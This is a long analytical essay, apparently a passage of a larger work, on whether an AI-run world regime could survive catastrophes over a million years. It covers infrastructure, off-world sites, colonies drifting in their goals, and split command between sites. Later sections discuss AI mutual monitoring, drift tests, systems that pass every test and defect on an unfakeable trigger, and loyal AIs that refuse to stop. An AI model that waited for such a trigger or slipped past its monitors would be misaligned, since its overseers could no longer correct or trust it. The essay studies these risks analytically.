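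Some raw materials come from even fewer places. Most of the world's purest quartz, which chipmakers need for the crucibles that hold molten silicon, comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. In September 2024 an ordinary hurricane, Helene, briefly shut the mines and interrupted a supply that factories on several continents depend on, although the factories had enough stock to prevent a serious shortage.

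Chip factories can recover quickly when only the buildings and equipment are damaged. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its tools working again within ten hours. It had experienced staff, intact power lines and suppliers who could deliver parts. A regime rebuilding from nothing would lack most of these.

Large data centres also cluster together. Oladimeji (2025) reports that Meta connected 129,000 Nvidia chips across five data centres to build what was then its largest supercomputer. The five stand next to each other, which allows fast connections between them but makes them poor backups for one another, because one large fire, flood or earthquake could reach them all.

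### How far automated repair has come

Robots already help to build and run data centres. *Meta's Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026) describes heavy machines helping to build solar power for Meta's Hyperion data centre. Meta also uses a self-driving vehicle to move server racks and another robot to track equipment inside some of its existing buildings.

Repairs are at an earlier stage. *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports trials of robots that swap cables and restart servers. The robots still need human supervision, and Techstrong.it lists speed, battery life and the complexity of the buildings among their limits. According to tbreak, Meta is also testing its inventory robot as an inspector, but the robot's camera cannot tell a red indicator light from a green one, so people still make some of the checks. A better camera would fix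 that, but robots would still have to handle the many small, unusual jobs that people now do without much thought.

The design study *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) estimates that robots would carry out about 400 repairs and replacements a year for each megawatt of computing in orbit. Only about 70 of these would deal with failed or worn-out parts. The rest would be planned replacements, partly to keep up with better technology, so a regime that had stopped improving its technology could skip some of them.

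Power and cooling work differently on the ground, so these figures are only a rough guide. For a site with 6 megawatts of computers, they imply about 2,400 operations and 40 tonnes of supplies a year. The work would take about 3,400 to 4,200 robot-hours a year, less than one robot could do working around the clock. Replacing parts is therefore a small job compared with making them.

Unusual repairs are harder to plan for. Turyshev wants no more than one operation in 1,000 to need outside help after the robots have tried again with other tools and other robots. At 2,400 operations a year, a site would still need help two or three times a year. Even at the stricter target of one in 10,000, it would face about 240,000 such problems in a million years, and a lone surviving site would have no outside help.

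### When machines might manage without people

In the 2026 debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon AI could sustain itself. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen.

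Much of the disagreement is about robots' bodies. Lee argues that a robot has to be cheap, durable and easy to repair, and that human hands are still far better at delicate work. A robot that needs a new elbow motor every week creates more work for other robots. He also points to Starship's delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago but still have not. Cotra thinks robots mainly lack intelligence, which is improving quickly, and that once they have it they will be able to do the remaining physical tasks.

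Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that workers have never written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, restarting the factories might take decades. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge, because automating chip-making is profitable, and that capable AI could recover the rest by trial and error.

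A regime of AI systems could store a copy of the AI that had learned to run each machine, which a company cannot do with its engineers. But the regular resets that Forethought proposes would erase any skill learned since the last tested version. The regime would need a way to save these skills without also saving changes to the AI's goals.

A regime with AGI would have the intelligence to sustain itself, but it could still depend on people if it had never built enough robots. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them going. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest, because this is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. If he is right, ordinary business would not make the regime fully self-sufficient, and the regime would have to pay for the remaining automation.

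### What would have to change

The regime would need several complete industrial regions, each able to make its own chips. Five computing sites would offer little protection if they all relied on one chip factory. If disasters destroyed each factory once in 1,000 years on average and rebuilding took 20 years, two independent factories would both be down about once every 26,000 years. The chance that all the factories are down at once at some point in a million years is 67% with three factories, 3% with four and 0.07% with five.

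If the regime lost every factory, it could still run for a while on stored chips. A site with 750 servers that loses 5% of them a year would need 3,750 spares to last a century. That is a modest stock for a world government, but it would be enough only if the chips still work after decades on a shelf.

Simpler chips would make independence much easier, because older designs need less precise machines and could be produced in more places. But they would be slower. If a site's chips were a hundred times less efficient, a power supply that could have run 750 human-level AI systems would run only seven or eight. That might be too few to govern a country but enough to direct the robots that rebuild a better factory. A careful regime could therefore use the best chips in normal times and keep the tools for making simple ones in each region.

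The regime would also want its sites to use different reactors, chips and software, to protect against design flaws. Each extra design needs its own spare parts, tests and repair skills, so five different sites would cost considerably more than five identical ones. The AI systems are the hardest part to vary. Copies of one system would share any hidden flaw, but separately built systems might interpret the regime's goals differently and disagree about which should be in charge after a disaster.

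## Spreading the regime across the Earth and into space

The farther apart a regime puts its sites, the fewer catastrophes can reach them all, but the harder the sites become to command. A base on the Moon would escape every eruption on Earth and still receive orders within two seconds. A colony around another star would escape almost any catastrophe in the solar system, but it would wait more than eight years for a reply to a question. Over a million years, a regime could gain a lot from one self-sufficient site off the Earth, but very little from leaving the solar system.

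| Location | One-way signal delay | What it escapes | What it still shares | What it needs to survive alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another continent | up to 0.1 seconds | Ashfall, earthquakes and smaller impacts elsewhere | Darkness, ice ages, solar storms | A complete industrial region |
| Deep underground | up to 0.1 seconds | Surface fires, falling debris, most radiation | Ice ages, long disruption of industry | Cooling, and factories that also survive |
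| Deep sea | up to 0.1 seconds | Ash, fires, most radiation | Long disruption of industry | Mines and factories, which are on land |
| Low Earth orbit | under 0.1 seconds | Ash, darkness, changes of climate | Solar storms | Constant launches from the Earth |
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | Eruptions, impacts and climate changes on Earth | Particle storms, nearby supernovae | Power through two-week nights, scarce carbon and nitrogen |
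| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | The same, and many solar storms | Some particle storms, nearby supernovae | A complete industrial economy |
| Nearest stars | over 4 years | Every disaster confined to the solar system | Nearby supernovae, gamma-ray bursts | An industry built from local materials |

Distance gives no protection against a hidden fault in the original AI system, because every colony would run a copy of it.

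### Sites on and under the Earth

Sites on different continents cannot all lie under the same thick ashfall, and a signal in optical fibre crosses half the planet in about a tenth of a second. However, all the sites would share an atmosphere. In simulations, the Toba eruption had much weaker effects in the Southern Hemisphere, so putting sites in both hemispheres would help after a similar eruption, but not after an impact that darkened the whole sky.

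Underground sites are safe from fires and falling debris, but they are hard to cool. Once temperatures have settled, a sealed spherical cavern loses heat to the surrounding rock at a rate of 4πkrΔT, where r is its radius, ΔT is how much warmer it is than the rock, and k is how well the rock conducts heat, typically about 3 watts per metre per degree. A cavern 100 metres wide and 30 °C warmer than the rock would lose only 57 kilowatts, while the reactor at a modest 10-megawatt site would give off 30,000 kilowatts.

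A buried site needs shafts or pipes to the surface, and ash or ice could block them. If the site were completely sealed off, it could power about two of its 750 servers. That might still be enough to run one or two AI systems until robots could reopen the shafts.

Seawater removes heat far better. In 2018 Microsoft sank a steel cylinder holding 864 servers in 35 metres of water off the Orkney Islands in Scotland, and raised it two years later. The servers had failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar ones on land. Microsoft suspected this was because the dry nitrogen inside prevented corrosion and there were no technicians to knock into the equipment.

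However, two years without repairs is far short of a million. The sea also falls by about 120 metres in an ice age, which would leave a site at that depth on dry land. A site a kilometre down would stay underwater and be very well shielded from neutrons. But nobody makes chips on the seabed, so the site would depend on factories ashore.

### Computers in orbit

Solar panels in orbit would keep working after an impact that darkened the ground. But an extreme particle storm could destroy almost all satellites at once. A satellite 500 km up also usually falls to Earth within about ten years if it stops firing its engines, because the thin air at that height slows it down.

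By December 2026 a few AI chips were working in orbit. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite with an Nvidia data-centre chip in November 2025. On 1 October 2026 Google launched one with four of its own AI chips, to test how well they withstand radiation, extreme temperatures and the forces of launch, which can reach ten times the force of gravity (Rojas 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). At the end of October Google announced that it had received the first AI response from one of these chips in orbit (Beals 2026, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*).

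Far larger projects are planned. In January 2026, SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, which it called a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization," meaning one that can use all the Sun's power (FCC 2026). The commission approved the project, Starmind, on 25 November.

The approval has conditions, as Riley (2026) explains in *FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers*. SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035 and the full million by 2040, or it loses the licence. It must also submit a final plan for dealing with debris before putting any satellite above 600 km. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the first satellite could reach orbit as early as the third quarter of 2027. Amazon, a competitor, told the FCC the scheme was "a lofty ambition rather than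 a real plan."

SpaceX's supplier for the computers is Nvidia, which on 1 December announced a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). Each SpaceX satellite would be 70 to 75 metres across (Szondy 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). Blue Origin has applied to launch up to 51,600 data-centre satellites. A consortium with money from the United Arab Emirates plans 50 Earth-observation satellites that carry AI (Amir 2026, *Europe and UAE plan $1 billion orbital data center*).

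Even a million satellites would make a poor backup for a regime. If each lasted five years, about as long as SpaceX's current internet satellites do, the regime would have to launch 200,000 replacements a year. A catastrophe that stopped launches for five years would leave it with few working satellites. The satellites would also share a manufacturer and a basic design, so they might offer less protection than five sites of different designs on the ground.

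### Settlement on the Moon and Mars

The Moon would be a much better refuge. It has no weather, and a few metres of soil on the roof would protect machines from most solar particles. The soil contains plenty of silicon, iron and aluminium. Carbon and nitrogen, which are used in chip-making chemicals, are scarce, though ice in dark craters near the poles may hold some. Leaving the Moon takes a speed of only 2.4 km per second, compared with 11.2 for the Earth, so a surviving lunar base could send robots back to Earth with fairly small rockets.

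Nobody has built any of this. The last people to walk on the Moon left in December 1972 after three days. In early 2025 the company Lonestar sent a data centre about the size of a hardback book to the Moon and reported that it worked on the way, but the lander fell over when it landed and soon lost power. NASA announced in August 2025 that it wanted a 100-kilowatt reactor ready to launch to the Moon by about 2030. The modest 10-megawatt site would need a hundred such reactors.

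Mars has more of what a colony needs, including water ice and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. It also has dark periods. In 2018 a global dust storm cut off the sunlight that powered NASA's Opportunity rover, which never worked again. The Curiosity rover kept working because it runs on heat from decaying plutonium. Between 2021 and 2023 a NASA experiment called MOXIE made a total of 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air. A rocket carrying four astronauts off Mars would need about 25 tonnes to burn its fuel. Robots could use a smaller rocket, but the colony would have to send many robots to rebuild the Earth.

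People have lived on the International Space Station since 2000. NASA reported in 2023 that the station could recycle 98% of its water, but all its spare parts still come from the Earth. No settlement of people or machines has yet supported itself beyond the Earth.

If a regime could build a self-sufficient colony on Mars, it would be much more likely to survive. If a catastrophe destroys every site on the Earth once in a million years on average, a regime with no other sites has a 63% chance of losing everything in a million years. If the regime also has a colony on Mars with the same risk from separate causes, and whichever planet survives takes 1,000 years to rebuild the other, the chance falls to about 0.2%. But if the colony needs even one essential part from the Earth, it will eventually fail after the Earth's sites are destroyed, unless the Earth recovers in time.

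### What distance does to command

Radio and laser signals travel at the speed of light, so no technology can shorten the delays in communicating across space. A reply from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds, short enough for an operator on Earth to steer a slow robot there. A reply from Mars takes between 6 and 44 minutes, and roughly every 26 months the Sun interrupts contact for about two weeks. The delays would matter more to fast AI systems. At a hundred times human speed, a system could do three days of human thinking while it waited 44 minutes for a reply.

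A regime could avoid much of the waiting by placing a copy of its governing AI at each site. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes small spacecraft that carry an AGI and tiny robots to another star, where they build an industry and a radio telescope to receive further instructions. But nothing would force the colony to listen for those instructions or obey them.

A site that can outlast the capital must have its own power station, factories and robots, as well as authority to act when no orders arrive. A government needs the same things to be independent. A governor who depends on the capital for soldiers and supplies has to obey it, but the regime could not starve a self-sufficient site into obedience. Sending forces could also take a long time, depending on where the site was. A spacecraft can reach the Moon in about three days, but suitable launch dates for Mars come about 26 months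 apart and the flight takes about seven months, so a force might arrive there almost three years after a revolt began.

Spain faced a milder version of this problem. Its orders took months to reach the Americas, and officials there could suspend an order they thought unsuitable with the phrase *obedezco pero no cumplo* ("I obey but do not carry out"). The system lasted about three centuries, until Napoleon captured the Spanish king in 1808 and local councils across the colonies took charge, many in the king's name. The colonies survived the disaster at the centre, but by 1826 the regime had lost all its territory on the American mainland. Unlike loyal AI systems, however, the colonies' officials and settlers had interests of their own.

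A regime might try to keep a colony partly dependent by supplying enough spare chips to last a century but keeping the chip factories on Earth, so that the colony could wait out a long recovery but not break away for good. The colony would still fail if the Earth took 200 years to recover, and a rebellious colony would have a century to learn to make its own chips. Making the colony shut down unless the Earth renewed a code would be worse, because the regime would lose its backup just when it needed it.

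Frequent software updates keep distant sites working the same way, but a faulty one could disable them all. A colony that tested every update for a year before installing it would be safer, but its software would be further behind the capital's.

### Whether distant colonies would keep the same goals

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that lock-in could survive even if colonies spread across the galaxy and lost contact with one another. Each expedition would carry a perfect copy of the original goals, and error correction would preserve it. The colonies might develop different ways to pursue those goals. If they met later, rules fixed before they separated would settle any differences.

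Such rules could settle many disputes. If two colonies want the same asteroid, for instance, a rule could give it to the older colony. The rules are less useful when the colonies disagree about facts. Suppose the rules require Mars to obey the Earth unless someone has tampered with the Earth's AI systems. After a catastrophe, the Earth orders Mars to send most of its robots, and the AI systems on Mars suspect tampering. Both sides may accept the rule and still disagree about whether Mars must obey.

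Inspection might help. MacAskill suggests that countries could trust AI-enforced treaties if each could examine the other's AI systems and verify their goals. A colony on another planet could transmit a copy of its AI for inspection, but the inspectors could not easily tell whether the copy matched the AI in charge. They would need to be at the colony, where they too would be out of their government's reach. A side that had already abandoned the original goals might also reject the rules.

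The economist Robin Hanson expects colonists to change in a predictable direction. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models a wave of settlement in which each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds" towards new stars. If a colony launches N seeds and it takes A seeds for one to survive the journey, the colony founds N/A new colonies on average, ignoring stars that others have already taken. The colonies at the front are those that maximise

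x/T, subject to N/A ≥ 1

where x is the distance to the next colony and T is the time between one generation of colonies and the next. Colonies at the front must move as fast as they can while still replacing themselves.

Colonies at the front of the expansion have nothing to spare for goals other than launching more seeds. Suppose that one seed in 1,000 survives and that a colony has just enough resources to launch 1,000. A colony that used half its resources to enforce a constitution could launch only 500, so it would leave half a successor on average, and its descendants would soon disappear from the front. After enough generations, the settlers at the front would be those who cared most about moving on, whatever goals the first expedition had.

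Hanson states the assumptions behind this result. Colonists' values must vary or be able to change, colonies must be free to act on them, and nobody can enforce ownership of unsettled stars. An AI-run regime would try to prevent all of this. Biologists use a simple formula for how far a trait shifts in one generation of selection:

R = h²S

Here S is how much the parents that reproduce differ from the average, and h² is the share of such differences that offspring inherit. If every colony has an identical copy of the original goals, any differences between colonies come from local circumstances. A new colony founded from the original copy inherits none of these differences, so h² is zero and selection has no effect.

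Copying would have to be perfect in practice, though, and *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply by Hanson, gives reasons to doubt that it would be. Cities and companies can last indefinitely but often change their values, and old software tends to stop working properly. The software analogy is only partly convincing, since a stored program does not change by itself and usually fails because people have changed the machines and programs around it. But a colony at another star would also face new surroundings, and its AI systems would have to learn from them. If new colonies inherited what their founders had learned, h² would no longer be zero.

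Hanson's selection effect also requires many generations of settlement, so it would barely affect a regime that settled five star systems and stopped. The regime would still be at risk if one colony broke away and started expanding again. If that colony doubled its number of systems every 1,000 years, it would have more than 1,000 after 10,000 years, while the regime still had four. Forethought says that a dominant regime could stop outsiders from settling space, but it would also have to stop its own colonies from expanding. Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

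### Whether colonies would become enemies

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that settling space would make humanity less safe, and rejects the common view that people need colonies to survive disasters on Earth. He expects colonies to become rivals with new means of destruction, including diverted asteroids. He also fears that building and running equipment in space would push the Earth towards a single authoritarian government. That might suit an AI-run regime, but rival colonies would threaten it too.

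Émile Torres, a philosopher whom Deudney influenced, argued in Nautilus that settling space could raise the risk of human extinction, because settlers would evolve in different directions and live too far apart for any central power to keep the peace. Each group would then have reason to fear the others and strike first. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, argues that this picture of a war of all against all is largely flawed. A critic in The Space Review objects that Deudney never compares the dangers of settling space with those of staying on Earth, and quantifies neither.

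Copied goals would weaken the motive to strike first but not remove it. Suppose a colony suspects that another colony has changed its goals and will destroy it. Striking first would save the colony if the suspicion is correct but destroy an ally if it is wrong. A colony that valued its ally's survival as much as its own would strike only if it thought the suspicion was more than 50% likely to be correct. Enemies with nothing in common would not mind destroying each other, so they might strike on much weaker suspicion. This reasoning ignores retaliation and the chance that the strike fails, which would both make attacking less attractive. But over a million years, evidence strong enough to cause a mistaken attack might still appear.

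MacAskill suggests that distant colonies might coexist without trust because star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. Whoever held a system first could then keep it indefinitely. An attacker would have to cross several light years with only what it could carry, while the defender could draw on the energy and materials of a whole star system. MacAskill acknowledges that earlier advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, did not last.

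Easy defence would protect breakaway colonies as well as loyal ones, so the regime could never retake a colony that had changed its goals. It could at most keep what it still had. Destroying a star system might be easier than conquering it. A one-tonne object at 90% of the speed of light would carry as much energy as 28,000 megatonnes of TNT, more than all the world's nuclear weapons. If it were launched from the nearest star, light from the launch would arrive less than six months before the object. At 99% of the speed of light, the warning would be about 16 days. A colony could protect itself by spreading out around its star, but it would then face the same problem of control on a smaller scale.

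### How far away is far enough

The Mars example gives a rough limit on how dangerous a colony can be. In the example, catastrophes destroy everything on Earth once in a million years on average, and the colony removes almost all of the risk that this would end the regime. If the colony had more than a one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying the regime or taking it over with different goals, the regime would be safer without it. A colony that left peacefully would do less harm, because the regime would lose only its backup. Nobody knows how to show that the risk from a colony is below this limit, and the limit would be even lower if catastrophes of that size are rarer than in the example.

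Over a million years, the Moon looks like the best compromise. A buried lunar base would escape every disaster that reaches machines through the Earth's air or climate, and the regime could still question its AI systems within seconds and send robots there within days. The base would need some industry of its own, but perhaps only enough to maintain a small group of AI systems and rebuild one factory on Earth. Mars would add some protection against solar storms, but the regime would have much less control over a base there.

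Settling around other stars would add very little protection over a million years. Apart from solar storms, the main natural hazards that could strike both the Earth and Mars are nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts. The chance of a supernova close enough to do serious damage is only about 0.2% over that time, and the same supernova might also damage colonies a few light years away. The journey is also far beyond present technology. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, is about one light day from the Earth, and at its speed a spacecraft would take about 75,000 years to reach the nearest star. MacAskill calls the energy needed for fast probes tiny, because minutes or hours of the Sun's output could send them to every star in the galaxy and to other galaxies. But one hour of that output is roughly 2 billion times the energy humanity uses in a year.

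As a middle course, Forethought proposes that a regime that wants to outlive the Earth settle a few solar systems close enough to exchange messages within a few years. Whether this would work depends largely on how fast ships can travel. A hostile fleet moving at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years to cross from the nearest star, enough time for the two governments to exchange about five rounds of questions and answers and perhaps clear up a misunderstanding. At 90% of the speed of light, the fleet would arrive in less than five years, before either side could receive a reply.

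## Revolt, division and rival successors after a catastrophe

A regime whose reactors and AI systems survive a catastrophe can still end if opponents seize them or the AI systems start to pursue different goals. To last, a totalitarian regime must eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, and no such state has come close to doing so. A catastrophe could bring all of these back, even after 100,000 years without them. Survivors might rebel, and sites that had lost contact with one another might become competitors.

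### A worked case: five sites lose contact

In one hypothetical case, AI systems run a world government from five buried sites, each on a different continent with its own reactor, factories and robots. The Canadian site is the capital. An extreme solar storm destroys most satellites and the public power grids, so the sites can no longer reach one another by satellite or internet.

At this stage the regime still has its command and its goals. Contact between continents would fail for months only if the regime had also neglected its radios or lost the codes that show which messages are genuine. Shortwave radio can reach other continents without satellites or cables once the upper atmosphere settles, usually within days. Even at 100 bits per second, it could carry about 200 megabytes in six months, enough for orders and reports but not for a copy of an AI system.

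The AI systems at each site now act alone. They can do most of their work, such as repairing pumps, without orders, but their instructions do not cover every case. Suppose the site in Chile can power either all its own computers or a nearby city's water supply, and the constitution requires it to protect both the government and the citizens. Its AI systems would normally ask the capital, but now they have to decide themselves.

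After 30 days of silence from the capital, the regime's rules give each site emergency powers. The AI systems in Chile may then command every robot in South America, ration electricity and suspend laws. These powers endanger the regime mainly if they do not end. If they last until the lawful government returns, the local systems must judge whether a returning government is lawful. A fixed limit of one year would avoid that problem but could leave a continent with no government if the capital never recovered.

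Communication returns after six months, and the AI systems in Canada order Chile to give up its emergency powers. But the systems in Chile have learned that radiation was much worse in Canada and that robots there restarted many computers from stored copies. They ask to check whether the Canadian systems' goals have changed. The Canadian systems refuse, because the Chilean systems have ruled alone for months and might have changed too, and both sites now claim authority.

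Computer engineers call a similar fault "split brain." In October 2018 GitHub, which hosts software projects, lost the connection to its main data centre for 43 seconds. Its software switched control to databases on the other side of the United States. When the link returned, each side had records that the other lacked, and the company took more than 24 hours to restore normal service.

The usual protection is to let only a majority make decisions. If command requires three of the five sites, two rival groups cannot both have it. But if all five lose contact with one another, none can govern, and if a catastrophe destroys three, the other two can never govern again. Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002 that a divided computer network must either leave some requests unanswered or risk giving inconsistent answers. A divided regime would likewise have to accept either a period without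 lawful command or some risk of two rival commands.

The regime would survive a civil war between its sites if one side regained control everywhere and enforced the same constitution. It would end if the winner had changed its goals, or if neither side could reunite the territory.

Some invented figures show how small the risk from each storm would have to be. Suppose half of all extreme solar storms cut the links for months, a tenth of those cuts produce rival claims, the rules fail to settle a tenth of the claims, and a quarter of the unsettled disputes end the regime. Each storm would then have a 1 in 800 chance of ending the regime. With about 500 storms expected in a million years, the regime would have only a 54% chance of surviving them all.

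### People act while the regime is weak

People could not do much harm by going on strike against a regime that needs no human workers, so they would have to attack it. Forethought argues that the regime could prevent attacks by assigning a loyal AI system to watch each person, although it expects much less surveillance to be enough. The regime might only need to stop people from acquiring extremely destructive weapons or leaving its territory to build a rival power.

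Full surveillance, with one server using 2022 chips for each of eight billion people, would use about 18 times the world's present electricity supply. If chips became 1,000 times as efficient, this would be feasible in normal times, but not during a long blackout. Five sites with 750 of these more efficient servers each could run 3.75 million AI watchers during a blackout, or one for every 2,100 people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had one full-time employee for every 180 people. An AI watcher could do more than a Stasi employee, but only where cameras and phones still had power.

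The regime's advantage in force might last longer. Suppose it normally has 100 times the fighting strength of its opponents, and a catastrophe destroys 90% of its forces and none of theirs. It is still ten times as strong as they are. If it has to divide its remaining forces equally among five isolated sites, each site is twice as strong as all the opponents together. The opponents could be stronger than a single site only if the regime had lost more than 95% of its forces and they all gathered in one place.

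Survivors would also be hungry and might not know whether the blackout was local or worldwide. Crowding, which Quiroz Flores and Smith connect with protest, would help them organise, but they would need weapons and a plan within months. A revolt is therefore most dangerous if it begins with people who already know how a site works, such as human technicians.

Forethought's main doubt about whether such a regime could keep control concerns computer security. A single attack might cause worldwide trouble under a highly centralised government, which it could not do in a decentralised world. A catastrophe that broke the links between the regime's sites would protect them from such an attack until the links were restored. Rebels who had secretly taken over one site could then send the others orders with valid codes.

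### Human rulers die or divide

A regime with human rulers could split because nobody knew who was in charge. When Tsar Alexander I of Russia died in 1825, his brother Constantine, who lived in Warsaw, had already secretly given up his right to the throne. The next brother, Nicholas, was in St Petersburg, and each swore allegiance to the other. Letters between them took days, and the confusion lasted more than two weeks. A group of officers then led about 3,000 soldiers in a revolt, some of whom thought they were defending Constantine. Nicholas's artillery crushed the revolt the same day.

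AI forces that served whoever held a certain office would face the same uncertainty about who held it. Their obedience could make a split deadlier, because perfectly loyal robots would fight for whichever claimant they had accepted. By contrast, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament during the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, and the coup collapsed.

A regime could give its potential successors parts of a secret code and accept as ruler anyone whom enough of them supported. Suppose five people on different continents hold the parts, and any three can rebuild the code. If each has a 30% chance of dying in a catastrophe, there is a 16% chance that fewer than three survive and no one can take command. With nine holders the chance falls to 0.4%, but up to three separate groups of three could each rebuild the code and name a different ruler. Requiring five of the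 nine would prevent rival groups, but would raise the chance of too few survivors to about 10%.

### Isolated AI systems disagree

A regime without human rulers would avoid succession disputes, but its AI systems could still disagree about what their goals required. Error correction cannot prevent this, because an AI system must keep learning in order to do its job, and what it learns might shift its goals.

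Forethought tentatively prefers central interpretation for a regime with complicated goals. A few systems would work out what the goals required, and the others would only have to be loyal to those interpreters and ask when unsure. If each part interpreted the goals for itself, their interpretations might diverge and lead to conflict. But a long blackout would cut sites off from the interpreters when the sites had the most new questions.

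Two sites isolated for six months could come to interpret the same constitution differently. If one has to feed starving towns, its AI systems might conclude that the constitution puts citizens' lives before public order. If the other has to fight off raids on its fuel store, its AI systems might conclude that order must come first, because without it everyone would die. Each interpretation would fit the original text and that site's experience. Both sites might pass a loyalty test, yet they would give opposite orders to the same robots.

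An isolated agent can also cause trouble by being too loyal. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese soldier on the Philippine island of Lubang, kept fighting for 29 years after the Second World War ended. He dismissed leaflets and newspapers about Japan's surrender as enemy tricks, and gave up in 1974 only when his former commander came to release him from his orders. An AI system that had learned to suspect forged messages might also refuse to stop, and the commander who could release it might no longer exist.

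People who share beliefs can still disagree about who should command them. In 1378 the Catholic cardinals elected a pope, declared a few months later that a mob had forced their choice, and elected another. Both men claimed to lead the same church, and each had successors. In 1409 a council tried to end the dispute by deposing both reigning popes and electing a new one, but the deposed popes refused to step down, which left three. Another council reunited the church in 1417. The papacy survived the 39-year split, although neither of the original rivals had an army that could destroy the other and all his supporters.

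Building more sites would raise the risk of such disputes. If each isolated site has a 2% chance of reaching a conclusion that the others reject, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with five sites and 33% with 20. The regime could reset the AI systems at the disputing sites and give the fresh copies both sides' records. That would probably work if both sides agreed, but a side that expected its opponent to control the records would have good reason to refuse.

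### An old version returns to a changed world

Restoration, or restarting the regime from stored copies, could bring back an AI system whose goals are intact but whose knowledge is thousands of years out of date. Suppose a vault's AI system sends out robots to protect citizens, but its list of citizens predates the catastrophe and includes no one now living nearby. The system might treat these people as intruders and treat newer AI systems it does not recognise as impostors. The AI systems could then fight each other even if they were all loyal to the same constitution.

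Forethought suggests having fresh AI copies judge hard cases. These copies would have had no time to drift, but they would have to learn enough about the present to decide. If the world had changed greatly, whoever briefed them could influence the verdict by choosing which facts to include and in what order.

The briefing problem also affects one of Forethought's tests for drift. A less informed AI system would judge a summary of a more informed system's decision, and object if the decision broke a rule that the judge would never want broken. But Forethought concedes that a good decision can sound terrible if the summary leaves out something important. For example, the judge might be told that a site had sealed a tunnel with 400 people inside, but not that this had saved 10,000 people from a flood. Forethought suggests setting strict standards for an accurate summary, or requiring the judge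 to be very sure before it objects. A regime would find those standards harder to meet in a ruined region where most of the records are missing.

If the judges cannot agree, Forethought recommends that the regime choose an option that is clearly not catastrophic, even if it is not the best. That is sensible advice when the regime has time to wait. After a catastrophe, there may be no clearly non-catastrophic option, because even postponing a decision about food or reactor cooling has serious consequences.

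### Why loyal AI systems might hold the regime together

Forethought's strongest reply is that a regime of loyal AI systems would have several defences, and a catastrophe would have to defeat all of them. Hunger, ageing and pressure from others change people's goals, but developers would have no reason to build these tendencies into an AI system. The regime could also train its systems in simulated crises where they play a decisive part or see another system behave suspiciously, and it could replace any system that failed.

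The systems would also watch one another. Supervisors that had seen less of the outside world would check the work of those that had seen more. For dangerous decisions, a few AI systems could propose plans and a majority of others would have to approve them, much as some armed forces require two people to launch a nuclear weapon. A disloyal system would then have to deceive several others at least as capable as itself. Whenever the regime caught a mistake, it could correct it in every copy.

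In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a blog post about lock-in, Holden Karnofsky argues that a society could keep copies of everything important and use them to reverse any unwanted change. He also expects advanced technology to make disruption by natural events extremely rare. He thinks competition between societies is the source of change most likely to remain, since one government can always attack another. A single world government would have no such competitor until a catastrophe split it in two.

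These defences look strong against an ordinary revolt and should also work against a single faulty AI system. Resetting that system takes only a trusted copy, a working computer and another system to detect the fault, and even a badly damaged site should have all three. A blackout of a few months might be too short for goals to drift far.

### When most of the AI systems are offline

The same defences would be weaker at a site that had lost most of its computing power. Suppose it can run only 750 AI systems and normally assigns half of them to supervise the others. That leaves 375 to run the reactor, distribute food, command the police and rebuild the region. Cutting supervision to a tenth of its systems would free 300 more for this work. A loyal site that was close to failing might make that choice, and then have too few supervisors to notice if its goals changed.

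Testing how an AI system would behave in a catastrophe is also hard. Forethought discusses AI systems that behave well in every test and badly only when they recognise something that the testers could not have faked. Its example is the two prime numbers that someone multiplied to get a very large number, which are easy to check but practically impossible for the testers to find. A real catastrophe might give a disloyal system a similar signal to wait for, because simulating months of consistent damage across the whole planet would take enormous resources.

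Forethought suggests that the regime could closely supervise a system whenever the system encounters something that no test could have included, or examine its internal computations for hidden plans. Little close supervision would be available in a blackout. Examining the computations in advance is more promising because the regime could spend centuries on it, but Forethought acknowledges significant uncertainty about how well anyone will understand the inner workings of future AI.

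Outnumbering its opponents helps the regime only while its AI systems act together. If half of them followed Canada and half followed Chile, the regime's huge advantage over human rebels would not matter in the main conflict. Rebels might even decide the outcome by helping one side, as Cortés's local allies did against the Aztecs.

### Whether copies share the same flaw

Checks by other AI systems are much less useful if the checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five systems misjudges 1% of cases. If their errors are independent, at least three will be wrong together in about 1 case in 100,000. If they share a flaw that affects 1 case in 1,000, the majority will be wrong at least 100 times as often, however many systems vote. Forethought accepts that redundancy removes only independent errors.

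Identical copies given identical information may all reach the same wrong answer. Forethought suggests varying the copies' experience and how each one hears about a case. That helps with errors that depend on the briefing, but not with a misunderstanding inherited from the original. A catastrophe might be the first event to expose such a flaw. For instance, every copy might have learned to treat a signal from the capital as proof that the government still existed. They would then all obey an automatic transmitter that kept running after everyone in charge had gone.

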